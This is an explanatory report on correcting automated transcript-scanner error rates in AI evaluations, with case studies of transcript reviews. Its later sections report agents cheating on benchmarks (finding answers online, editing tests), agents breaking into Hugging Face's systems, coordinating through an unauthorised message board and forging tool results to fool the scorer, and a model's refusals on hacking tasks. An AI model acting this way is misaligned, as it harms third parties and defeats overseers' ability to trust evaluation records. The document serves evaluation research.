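The correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. For Sonnet 4.6 on tool failures, sensitivity and specificity were 0.17 and 0.92, which gives a denominator of 0.09. A one-point change in the flag rate would move the corrected rate by 11 points. The formula can also give impossible results, such as a corrected rate of −7% when specificity is 0.84 and the flag rate is 12%. An evaluator can report zero, but should also suspect that the scanner raises fewer false alarms on these transcripts than on those used to measure its specificity.

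A margin of error for the corrected rate therefore has to include the uncertainty in the scanner's error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, provide a formula for this. Leaving out their small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected rate is

(A + B + C) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

where

- A = flag rate × (1 − flag rate) / number of transcripts scanned
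- B = (1 − true rate)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / number of clean transcripts checked
- C = (true rate)² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / number of true cases checked

In a hypothetical evaluation with 1,300 transcripts, people label a random 300 and find 50 true cases and 250 clean transcripts. The scanner flags 35 of the true cases and 40 of the clean ones, so its sensitivity is 0.70 and its specificity is 0.84. It also flags 25% of the other 1,000. The corrected rate is 17%, with a margin of error of 9.4 percentage points.

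A margin calculated from the 1,000 labels alone would be 2.7 points, but it would be centred on the wrong figure of 25%. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, intervals around the uncorrected rate hardly ever contained the true value, except at a few true rates where the errors happened to cancel. Scanning more transcripts does not help much, because the corrected rate in the example would still have a margin of 8.0 points with unlimited scanning. More than half of the variance comes from uncertainty in specificity, because most transcripts are clean and a small error in the estimated false-alarm rate affects all of them.

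Lee and colleagues suggest labelling the mix of true and clean transcripts that makes the interval shortest. In this example, their shortcut gives about 2.2 clean transcripts for each true case, but it assumes a nearly perfect scanner. Their full variance formula gives a ratio of 4 to 1.

People found 50 true cases among the 300 records they labelled, which also gives a direct estimate of 17% for the true rate, with a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. The corrected scanner rate has more than twice that margin because the correction uses the human labels only to measure the scanner's errors, not to estimate the true rate.

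Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected rate is more precise than an estimate from human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the scanner cannot help at any true rate unless both exceed about 0.85, even with unlimited scanning. When both are 0.95, it helps only if the true rate is between about 6% and 94%. So for rare faults, even a good scanner may not improve on having people read a simple random sample. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two model responses, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

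The correction is more useful when the human labels come from an earlier set of transcripts. The earlier set can contain a different share of true cases, because the formula uses only the scanner's error rates. The scanner's error rate on true cases must be the same in both sets, and so must its error rate on clean ones.

### Prediction-powered inference

If people have labelled a random part of the same transcripts, a different method makes better use of their work. Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, starts from the scanner's flag rate on the unchecked transcripts and adjusts it by the average difference between human and scanner labels on the checked ones:

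estimate = flag rate on unchecked transcripts + (share true − share flagged) on checked transcripts

In the example, people found 50 true cases among the 300 checked transcripts, while the scanner flagged 75. The scanner's rate was too high by 25/300, or 8.3 percentage points, and subtracting this from 25% gives a corrected rate of 16.7%. The method does not need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, note that survey statisticians already knew this calculation as the difference estimator.

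A refinement called PPI++ reduces the scanner's influence when its labels are poor:

estimate = share true on checked transcripts + λ × (flag rate on unchecked − flag rate on checked)

Setting λ to 0 uses only the human labels, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. The evaluator calculates λ from how closely the two sets of labels agree. In the example, λ is about 0.3.

The next table compares the methods on the invented evaluation and adds a better scanner with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.98. The margins come from the published variance formulas.

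| Method | First scanner | Better scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected flag rate | 25.0% ± 2.7 | 17.5% ± 2.4 |
| Human labels only | 16.7% ± 4.2 | 16.7% ± 4.2 |
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | 16.7% ± 9.4 | 16.7% ± 3.2 |
| PPI | 16.7% ± 5.5 | 16.7% ± 3.0 |
| PPI++ | 16.7% ± 3.9 | 16.7% ± 2.5 |

With the first scanner, ordinary PPI is less precise than the human labels alone. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) also warns that ordinary PPI can lose precision when predictions are poor. With the same scanner, PPI++ is slightly more precise than the human labels alone, and the gain is the same as from 60 extra labels. The better scanner helps far more, because 300 human labels combined with its output are as precise as about 830 human labels alone.

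Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has lower variance in large samples than the correction based on sensitivity and specificity. For yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any estimate can be without further assumptions.

These results depend on people checking a random subset of the transcripts. Suppose the evaluator instead measured the first scanner's errors on a test set in which half the transcripts were true cases. The scanner would flag 43% of that set, 7 points too few, so PPI would raise the flag rate from 25% to 32%, nearly twice the true rate. The correction by sensitivity and specificity would still give 17%. Lee and colleagues prefer this older correction and Chen and colleagues favour PPI because they have different sources of human labels in mind. When people have checked more flagged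 than unflagged transcripts from the same collection, PPI needs the same weights as any other estimate from a stratified sample.

PPI++ also needs enough human labels to set λ. For normally distributed data, Mani and colleagues show that it beats human labels alone only if the correlation between the two sets of labels is above

1 / √(number of human labels − 2)

This is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.10 for 100. For yes-or-no labels, the rule is only a guide, and the researchers provide a separate calculation. The first scanner's correlation with the human labels is 0.46, so it would pass easily with 300 labels.

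Small samples can also make the margins too narrow, because the same human labels set λ and measure the remaining error. In a test on human preference data, *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports that PPI intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time with 100 labels and 92% with 400. The corresponding figures for PPI++ were 91% and 95%. Mani and colleagues recommend cross-fitting, in which each half of the labels sets λ for the other half. This makes the variance estimate less biased but makes λ noisier.

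Developing the scanner on the same labels causes a similar problem. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes simulations in which researchers fitted a prediction rule to the labelled data and then used the same data to correct it. When 10% of the data had labels, the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 58% of the time. A poor rule chosen in advance only made the intervals wider. The correction therefore needs human labels that nobody used to develop the scanner, as does a test of the scanner's accuracy.

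### Comparing two models

An evaluator who compares several models may want to measure a scanner's error rates once and use them for every model. This saves labelling, but it is risky if the scanner judges one model's transcripts more accurately than another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this approach with Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic subjects. The questions had known answers, so Fiedler could compare each estimated difference in accuracy with the true one.

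The table shows his results with Mistral Large as the judge, in percentage points. A positive number means that Gemma did better.

| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Uncorrected | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Corrected, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
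| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, the correction with shared error rates made a wrong result much worse and gave it an interval that excluded zero. The judge was far better at grading Qwen's answers than Gemma's. Its sensitivity and specificity summed to 1.38 for Qwen and 1.09 for Gemma, and a sum of 1 is no better than guessing. The correction divides by this sum minus 1, so a sum close to 1 magnifies any mismatch between the models.

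PPI++ got the direction of the difference right but overstated its size, and its interval still missed the true value. With a judge this poor, none of the methods produced an estimate that was both precise and correct.

Fiedler recommends calculating the sum for each model and checking whether the two sums differ. This check was not enough for the mathematics results. The interval for the difference included zero, so sharing the error rates seemed defensible, but the shared correction still produced a clear advantage for Qwen where there was almost none. A close comparison therefore needs separate human labels for each model.

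He also proposes a checklist for published results. A report should name the correction, if any, give the number of human labels, and say whether the models shared them. It should also give sensitivity and specificity with their intervals, and say which kinds of chance variation the margin covers, such as the choice of test items or repeated runs of the judge. If the error rates look bad, the evaluator should weaken the claim instead of choosing the method with the most favourable result.

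Fiedler's study does not cover dependent test items, so evaluations with repeated runs need an extra step. The evaluator can resample whole tasks, keeping both models' runs of a task together, and repeat the entire correction on each resample. If the human labels come from those tasks, each label should stay with its task.

### A statistical model of the graders

The methods above correct an average. A regression model can instead estimate how each grader, each model and each task affects the score. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, propose this for automated graders. For a yes-or-no label, the simplest version is

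log-odds of a flag = baseline + grader effect + model effect

The log-odds of a probability q are ln(q / (1 − q)). For scores from 1 to 10, the same sum gives a position on a hidden scale, and the regression estimates the cutpoints that divide this scale into ten ranges, one for each score.

In the paper's running example, an imaginary researcher grades 50 answers from each of two models and has an automated grader score the same 100 answers. A single regression estimates how strict the automated grader is compared with her and which model gives better answers. The regression is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each effect, which the researchers consider important when there are few human grades.

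Adding a term for each pairing of grader and model to the regression shows whether a grader favours models from its own family. When there are several graders, the regression can group human and automated graders separately. It can then estimate the average gap between the two groups and use each group's results to steady the estimates for its graders with few scores. Repeated attempts at an easy task tend to score alike, and a term for each task accounts for this.

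The regression can also help explain why graders disagree. In one simulated case, agreement between graders was worse than chance, but it rose substantially after the researchers adjusted for each grader's average strictness. The graders had mostly ranked the answers alike but used the scale differently. An evaluator can correct for a constant difference in strictness, but inconsistent grading would need a better rubric or grader.

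All of the examples use simulated data, so they show what the method can recover when its assumptions hold. For real transcripts, the results depend on the form of the statistical model. The simplest version assumes that a grader shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every AI model under test.

This assumption fails for the scanner with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.84. When 17% of transcripts are true cases, the scanner flags 25%, which raises the odds from 1:5 to 1:3. If the true rate for a second model were 5%, the scanner would flag 19% of its transcripts, mostly false alarms. Removing the same shift in log-odds from that figure would give an estimate of 12%, more than twice the true rate.

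Adding a regression term for each pairing of grader and model can fix this, but only if people also grade some of the second model's transcripts. Without those human grades, nobody can tell from the data whether the scanner is harsher on that model or the model really has more faults. *Skewed Score* recommends fitting the regression with and without these terms and comparing how well each version predicts scores left out of the fit.

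## What checks of evaluation records have found

Researchers who re-read evaluation transcripts in 2025 found faults in all four cases below, but only one team published a new score for the same model. Those models are now old, and their scores are only of historical interest. Two cases from 2026 raise harder problems. In the first, the score depends almost entirely on how the evaluator counts runs that involved cheating. In the second, the agents had tampered with their own transcripts.

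### Refusals and missing tool calls at UK AISI

UK AISI originally found that the newest model from each of two developers solved 55% of 71 hacking tasks at least once in ten attempts. To check this result, researchers read a sample of failed runs and computed message lengths and tool use for all 6,390 transcripts. They also ran a scanner based on GPT-4.1 over a small subset. The scanner was less reliable on whole transcripts, so UK AISI gave it one message at a time. Scanning 90 failed runs cost about £30 for each statement the scanner looked for. People spot-checked its labels but did not measure its error rate.

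The researchers noticed the worst fault, B4's refusals, while reading the sample of failed runs. They then realised how common the refusals were because many B4 transcripts were unusually long. B4 called the tool for submitting flags about 60,000 times in 710 attempts, or roughly 85 times per attempt. The caption to the study's chart of tool calls attributes this heavy use to B1, which seems to be a mistake.

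Other models had trouble with the evaluation software, which inserted a prompt telling them to continue whenever a message contained no tool call. B1, B2 and B3 called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, and two agents were below 50%, according to UK AISI's shorter post. The repeated prompts used up tokens and filled the context window, which may have lowered performance. In the scanned runs, the same three models often wrote that the task was unsolvable, asked for more information or gave the user instructions. Two models from the other developer hardly used their reasoning mode, although the researchers had set it to "high".

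UK AISI did not publish a corrected pass rate. It wrote that B4 might have scored much higher without the refusals, but that it could not tell from the data how much higher. The size of the effect depends on how the refusals were distributed across tasks. Suppose B4 would solve a certain task in 20% of genuine attempts. In ten such attempts, it would solve the task at least once 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If it refused three of the ten, the figure would still be 79%, but if it refused all ten, the figure would be zero. Refusals scattered evenly over the tasks would therefore have lowered this score only a little, while refusals concentrated on certain tasks would have removed those tasks from the test. The second case seems closer to what happened, because in a sample of failed attempts at ten tasks, B4 hardly used the command line or Python on seven of them.

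### A repaired environment on InterCode

The one new score came from Transluce's use of Docent on InterCode, a benchmark that evaluators use to assess cyber risk. GPT-4o had originally solved 68.6% of the tasks. Transluce used Docent to analyse the transcripts and found that the agent was trying to use software packages missing from the test environment. After Transluce added the packages, GPT-4o's solve rate rose to 78%. If nothing else changed, the missing packages accounted for about 30% of the original failures.

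Transluce's short announcement mentions no human review of Docent's findings, but rerunning the tasks with the packages added also tested the findings, because irrelevant packages should not have helped. The improvement is stronger evidence that the packages mattered than a reviewer's opinion would be, although the announcement gives no margin of error and some of the gain could be ordinary variation between runs.

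The same repair would be a mistake on CORE-Bench, which leaves packages out on purpose.

### Leaked examples and blocked tasks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. They used Docent to apply written rubrics to 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks, about 7.5% of their 21,730 runs. The rubrics covered violated instructions, failed tool calls, self-correction, verification, obstacles in the environment and shortcuts.

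Their most consequential finding came from a fourth benchmark, TAU-bench, which tests customer service. Its official software includes an agent that receives a few example conversations before it starts. Analysis with Docent showed that these examples came from the benchmark itself, so the agent had seen some of the test material. Kapoor and colleagues had already paid for the runs, but they excluded all of that agent's results. Anyone else who used the official agent would have had the same problem.

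The other findings did not lead to corrected scores. On AssistantBench, which tests web research, Docent identified eight cases in which an agent had found the benchmark's answers online. Some low scores on the same benchmark were partly the evaluators' fault, because agents received conflicting instructions. The benchmark's instructions were to return an empty answer if they could not find the information, while the agent software's were to answer anyway and mark the answer as uncertain. Some models explained why they were not answering, and the scorer marked this as wrong.

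People checked Docent's work by reading a sample of the logs it had flagged. This measures how often its flags were right but not how many cases it missed, so there could have been more than eight cases of copied answers.

A score can be correct even when a flag on it is accurate. In about 40% of failed tasks, agents met at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing package. But agents can meet an obstacle and fail for another reason, and some of the missing packages on CORE-Bench were presumably intended. The evaluators therefore probably caused well below 40% of the failures.

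### CAISI's search for cheating

CAISI re-examined old transcripts from its own evaluations to check whether agents had passed tasks by cheating (*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, 2025). Three language models read each transcript, along with a rubric, the original score and information about the intended solution. Each model could report several kinds of cheating, with a confidence from 1 to 10, a reason and the relevant message numbers. A case counted as a detection if the average confidence was at least 5.

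People confirmed every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported:

| Benchmark | How agents passed | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 tasks | Found the flag or a walkthrough online | GPT-5: 3, o3: 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 tasks | Read a later version of the software, which contained the fix | o3: 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 tasks | Passed the tests without properly fixing the software | o4-mini: 5 |
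| CVE-Bench, 15 tasks | Produced the required effect without using the intended vulnerability | Several, by at least five models |

CAISI did not publish corrected scores, but some are easy to estimate. Each model attempted each SWE-bench task once, so counting the confirmed cases as failures would lower o4-mini's score by 1.0 percentage point and o3's by 0.4. On Cybench, the number of attempts varied between models. Counting GPT-5's three cases as failures would lower its score by 7.5 points if it had attempted each task only once, and by less if it had made more attempts.

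CAISI warns that its tool may have missed cases, so these figures are minimums. The averaging rule could be one reason for missed cases. If a reviewer that reports nothing counts as zero, a case that only one of the three reviewers detects cannot reach an average of 5, even at full confidence.

Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none succeeded. On SWE-bench, several models edited the tests, which had no effect because the scoring software restores the originals. These attempts still matter to someone who wants to know how a model behaves, but the evidence for them is weaker because the human confirmation that CAISI describes covered only the successful cases.

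CAISI argues that spot checks may be too small to find rare cheating, and its figures support this. Someone who read 30 randomly chosen transcripts from o4-mini's 498 SWE-bench transcripts would have had a 73% chance of missing all five cases of cheating.

As a result of the search, CAISI planned to adopt a new version of CVE-Bench, whose developers had closed several loopholes, and to change how it ran SWE-bench. CAISI had allowed internet access on SWE-bench so that agents could install software, but o3 used it to look up the fixes.

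### Three time horizons for one model

Cheating can change a result by far more than a percentage point. METR reports a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR estimates this by fitting a curve to the model's success rates on tasks of different lengths and finding where the curve crosses 50%.

In June 2026, METR published three values for OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The values differ because each counts the runs in which the model cheated differently. METR considers none of them robust.

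An invented example shows how the counting rule can have such a large effect. A model attempts a 20-hour task ten times. It succeeds honestly in four runs, passes by cheating in three and fails in three.

| Treatment of the cheating runs | Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 4/10 = 40% | Below 20 hours |
| Left out | 4/7 = 57% | Above 20 hours |
| Counted as successes | 7/10 = 70% | Above 20 hours |

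If the success rate falls by 10 points each time the task length doubles, a model that succeeds on 40% of 20-hour tasks has a horizon of 10 hours, and one that succeeds on 70% of them has a horizon of 80 hours. A 30-point difference in the success rate therefore produces an eightfold difference in the horizon. METR's highest value is about 24 times its lowest.

Each rule also depends on a doubtful assumption. Counting the cheating runs as failures assumes the model could not have solved those tasks honestly. Leaving the runs out assumes it would have solved those tasks as often as the others. Counting them as successes treats cheating as the ability the test was meant to measure. Even a perfect review of the transcripts could only identify the runs with cheating, not show what the model would have done in them otherwise.

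The highest values are also less reliable if the test contains few tasks of that length, because the estimate then depends on extending the curve beyond the data. A 270-hour task, for example, is nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

### Two accounts of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were attempting ExploitGym, which tests the ability to exploit software vulnerabilities. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and the research organisation Redwood Research published a joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the reports run to 37 and 91 pages.

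| | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | May to late July | 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all data from 7 July onwards |
| Access | Its own systems and staff, and information from affected companies | Records supplied by OpenAI, and conversations with nine of its researchers |
| Time | Several weeks | Six days on OpenAI's premises, with writing done elsewhere |
| Outside help | The security company CrowdStrike, and the METR and Redwood investigation | None described |
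| Control of the text | Its own | OpenAI could remove non-public information |

The outside investigators worked mainly from two sets of records. One was about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. The other was 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

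OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. To find out how much was missing, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for transcripts from the agents that had written them. Fifteen messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of these to a transcript. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages about the attack and could trace about a quarter. Most of the relevant activity was therefore missing from the first set of transcripts.

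OpenAI then ran a simple search for any agent that had used the board and supplied another 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set. The investigators drew 100 new messages and found the exact action behind 93 of them and a probable author for another six. They concluded that the agents in their records were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. This claim is slightly stronger than the sample alone supports, since 99 out of 100 is compatible with a true share as low as 94.6%.

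The investigators discovered that agents had forged some of the tool results in their own transcripts only after examining the larger set of transcripts. They found clear evidence of forgery in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. Reviewers could not rely on the tool results in these transcripts as evidence of what had happened.

All the forgeries the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise. They looked for more ambitious ones and found none, but note that a good enough forgery would leave no trace in the transcript. The agents' reasoning suggests that they were trying to deceive the automated scorer, which they assumed would read the transcript to see how they had obtained the flag. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had not implemented such a check, so an agent could have passed by submitting a flag obtained by cheating.

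GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading for the outside investigation. It searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents, and rated each example it found from 1 to 5. Other instances of the model followed up on these results and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. People read selected passages and tried to spot-check the rest, but had to rely on the model for much of it. They did not have time to read much of the output from several of the searches.

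The investigators caught several errors. The model left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the forged tool results. When the model summarised a transcript, it often adopted the agent's point of view. In one case, an agent gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-sounding description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

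Using GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records also created a conflict of interest, because it was one of the two models involved in the attack and accounted for about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it had lied in its analysis, but could not rule this out. A model from another company would have avoided this conflict, although it might still have overlooked some of the same things.

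Some published figures depend heavily on definitions. The search for tampering found that at least 20% of agents clearly expressed interest in altering their transcripts. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and also counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer, were about 50%.

Less is known about how OpenAI read its own records. Its researchers told the outside investigators that they were using dedicated monitoring systems to look for severe deception. At that point, the systems had found nothing notable in the transcripts they had scanned.

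Both reports attribute most of the attack to an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, with GPT-5.6 Sol in a smaller role. Both also describe agents coordinating through the message board and date the break-in to 11–13 July. This agreement is weak confirmation because OpenAI supplied the outside investigators' data, and OpenAI's report drew on their work. Wijk and colleagues did not see that report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their task.

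The two accounts differ most clearly on the agents' motive. OpenAI writes that agents inferred that Hugging Face might host models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the main aim was to learn how the scorer worked, and that stealing answers was less important. Their explanation better fits many of the agents, which had been given tasks that were impossible to solve as intended and already knew how to produce the flags. These agents had little use for a stolen solution but good reason to find out what the scorer would accept. However, their conclusion relies on reasoning that GPT-5.6 Sol had selected and interpreted. The accounts are also partly compatible, since both describe the attack as a means of passing the evaluation.

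OpenAI's account covers earlier warnings that were outside the other investigation's scope. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported unusual network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and knew that agents were using an improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. Staff therefore had the relevant records two weeks before the attack but misjudged their importance. OpenAI now says some early signals could have led to a faster response.

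The outside report contains much more of the agents' reasoning than OpenAI's report does. The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises OpenAI's report for including almost no verbatim reasoning. Without that reasoning, its readers have little basis for judging the company's explanation of the motive.

### What outsiders need to repeat a check

How much of the work an outsider can repeat varies widely between cases. Kapoor and colleagues published all their agent logs and the software that ran the evaluations, so anyone can apply a different scanner to the same transcripts or read those Docent did not flag. UK AISI published its scanner's instructions but withheld the exact system message and the model names, and its tasks are private. CAISI published short excerpts and charts of its detections, and some of its CVE-Bench tasks are also private.

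An outsider checking published labels needs the transcripts and the original label for each one. They also need the task, the intended solution and the scoring rule to judge whether a label is right. Repeating an automated review also requires the scanner's instructions, its model's name and version, and the threshold for flagging.

The outsider also needs a way to tell whether transcripts are missing. Wijk and colleagues could compare the transcripts with a second record, the message board. Without it, they might not have realised how much was missing from the first set of transcripts. In an ordinary evaluation, the outsider can compare the transcripts with a list of planned runs.

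Large reviews also take a lot of computing power. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI in six days. OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute and switched off the filters that had at first stopped GPT-5.6 Sol from analysing material about hacking. An outsider with an ordinary account would have had trouble repeating the analysis, even with access to every transcript.

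Transcripts are sometimes the only evidence left. OpenAI has deactivated the internal model behind most of the attack, and the outside investigators could not run it. Kapoor and colleagues found that providers sometimes replace even public models without notice and keep the same name, so a new run may test a different model from the one in the log.

Time also limits these checks. Before its own report appeared, METR had called for independent investigations of such incidents and, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, acknowledged that a full one could take weeks or months. The investigation it then carried out was much narrower and did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training.

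### Reasons for withholding transcripts

Withholding transcripts can help keep a test usable. UK AISI did not publish its system message because it saw a small risk to the validity of future evaluations. A transcript of a successful run can do more harm because it contains a solution. Agents in both Kapoor and colleagues' and CAISI's evaluations found answers online, and published transcripts would give later agents more places to find them.

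Transcripts of hacking evaluations can also contain working attack methods, passwords, or information about companies that had no part in the test. OpenAI's report withholds the name of one affected company.

Developers also have commercial reasons to withhold information. OpenAI removed details such as how it had trained the internal model. The investigators' private report included more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed them to publish 30 word for word, so they paraphrased some of the others.

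Most of these reasons justify keeping transcripts from the public but not from a reviewer who has agreed to confidentiality. OpenAI, for example, gave the outside investigators more than a thousand transcripts that it described as unredacted. Readers then have to trust the reviewers, and the terms of access affect how far they can. Wijk and colleagues took no payment apart from the free credits. They stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that knowing their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some decisions about drafting and redactions.

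A reader commenting on an online copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive. The reader wanted the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes, and suggested that the law should require both after serious incidents.

The outside report partly addresses the problem by stating on its first page that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. OpenAI had agreed in advance that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their access. Readers cannot verify the statement, but they would have known if the investigators had refused to make it.
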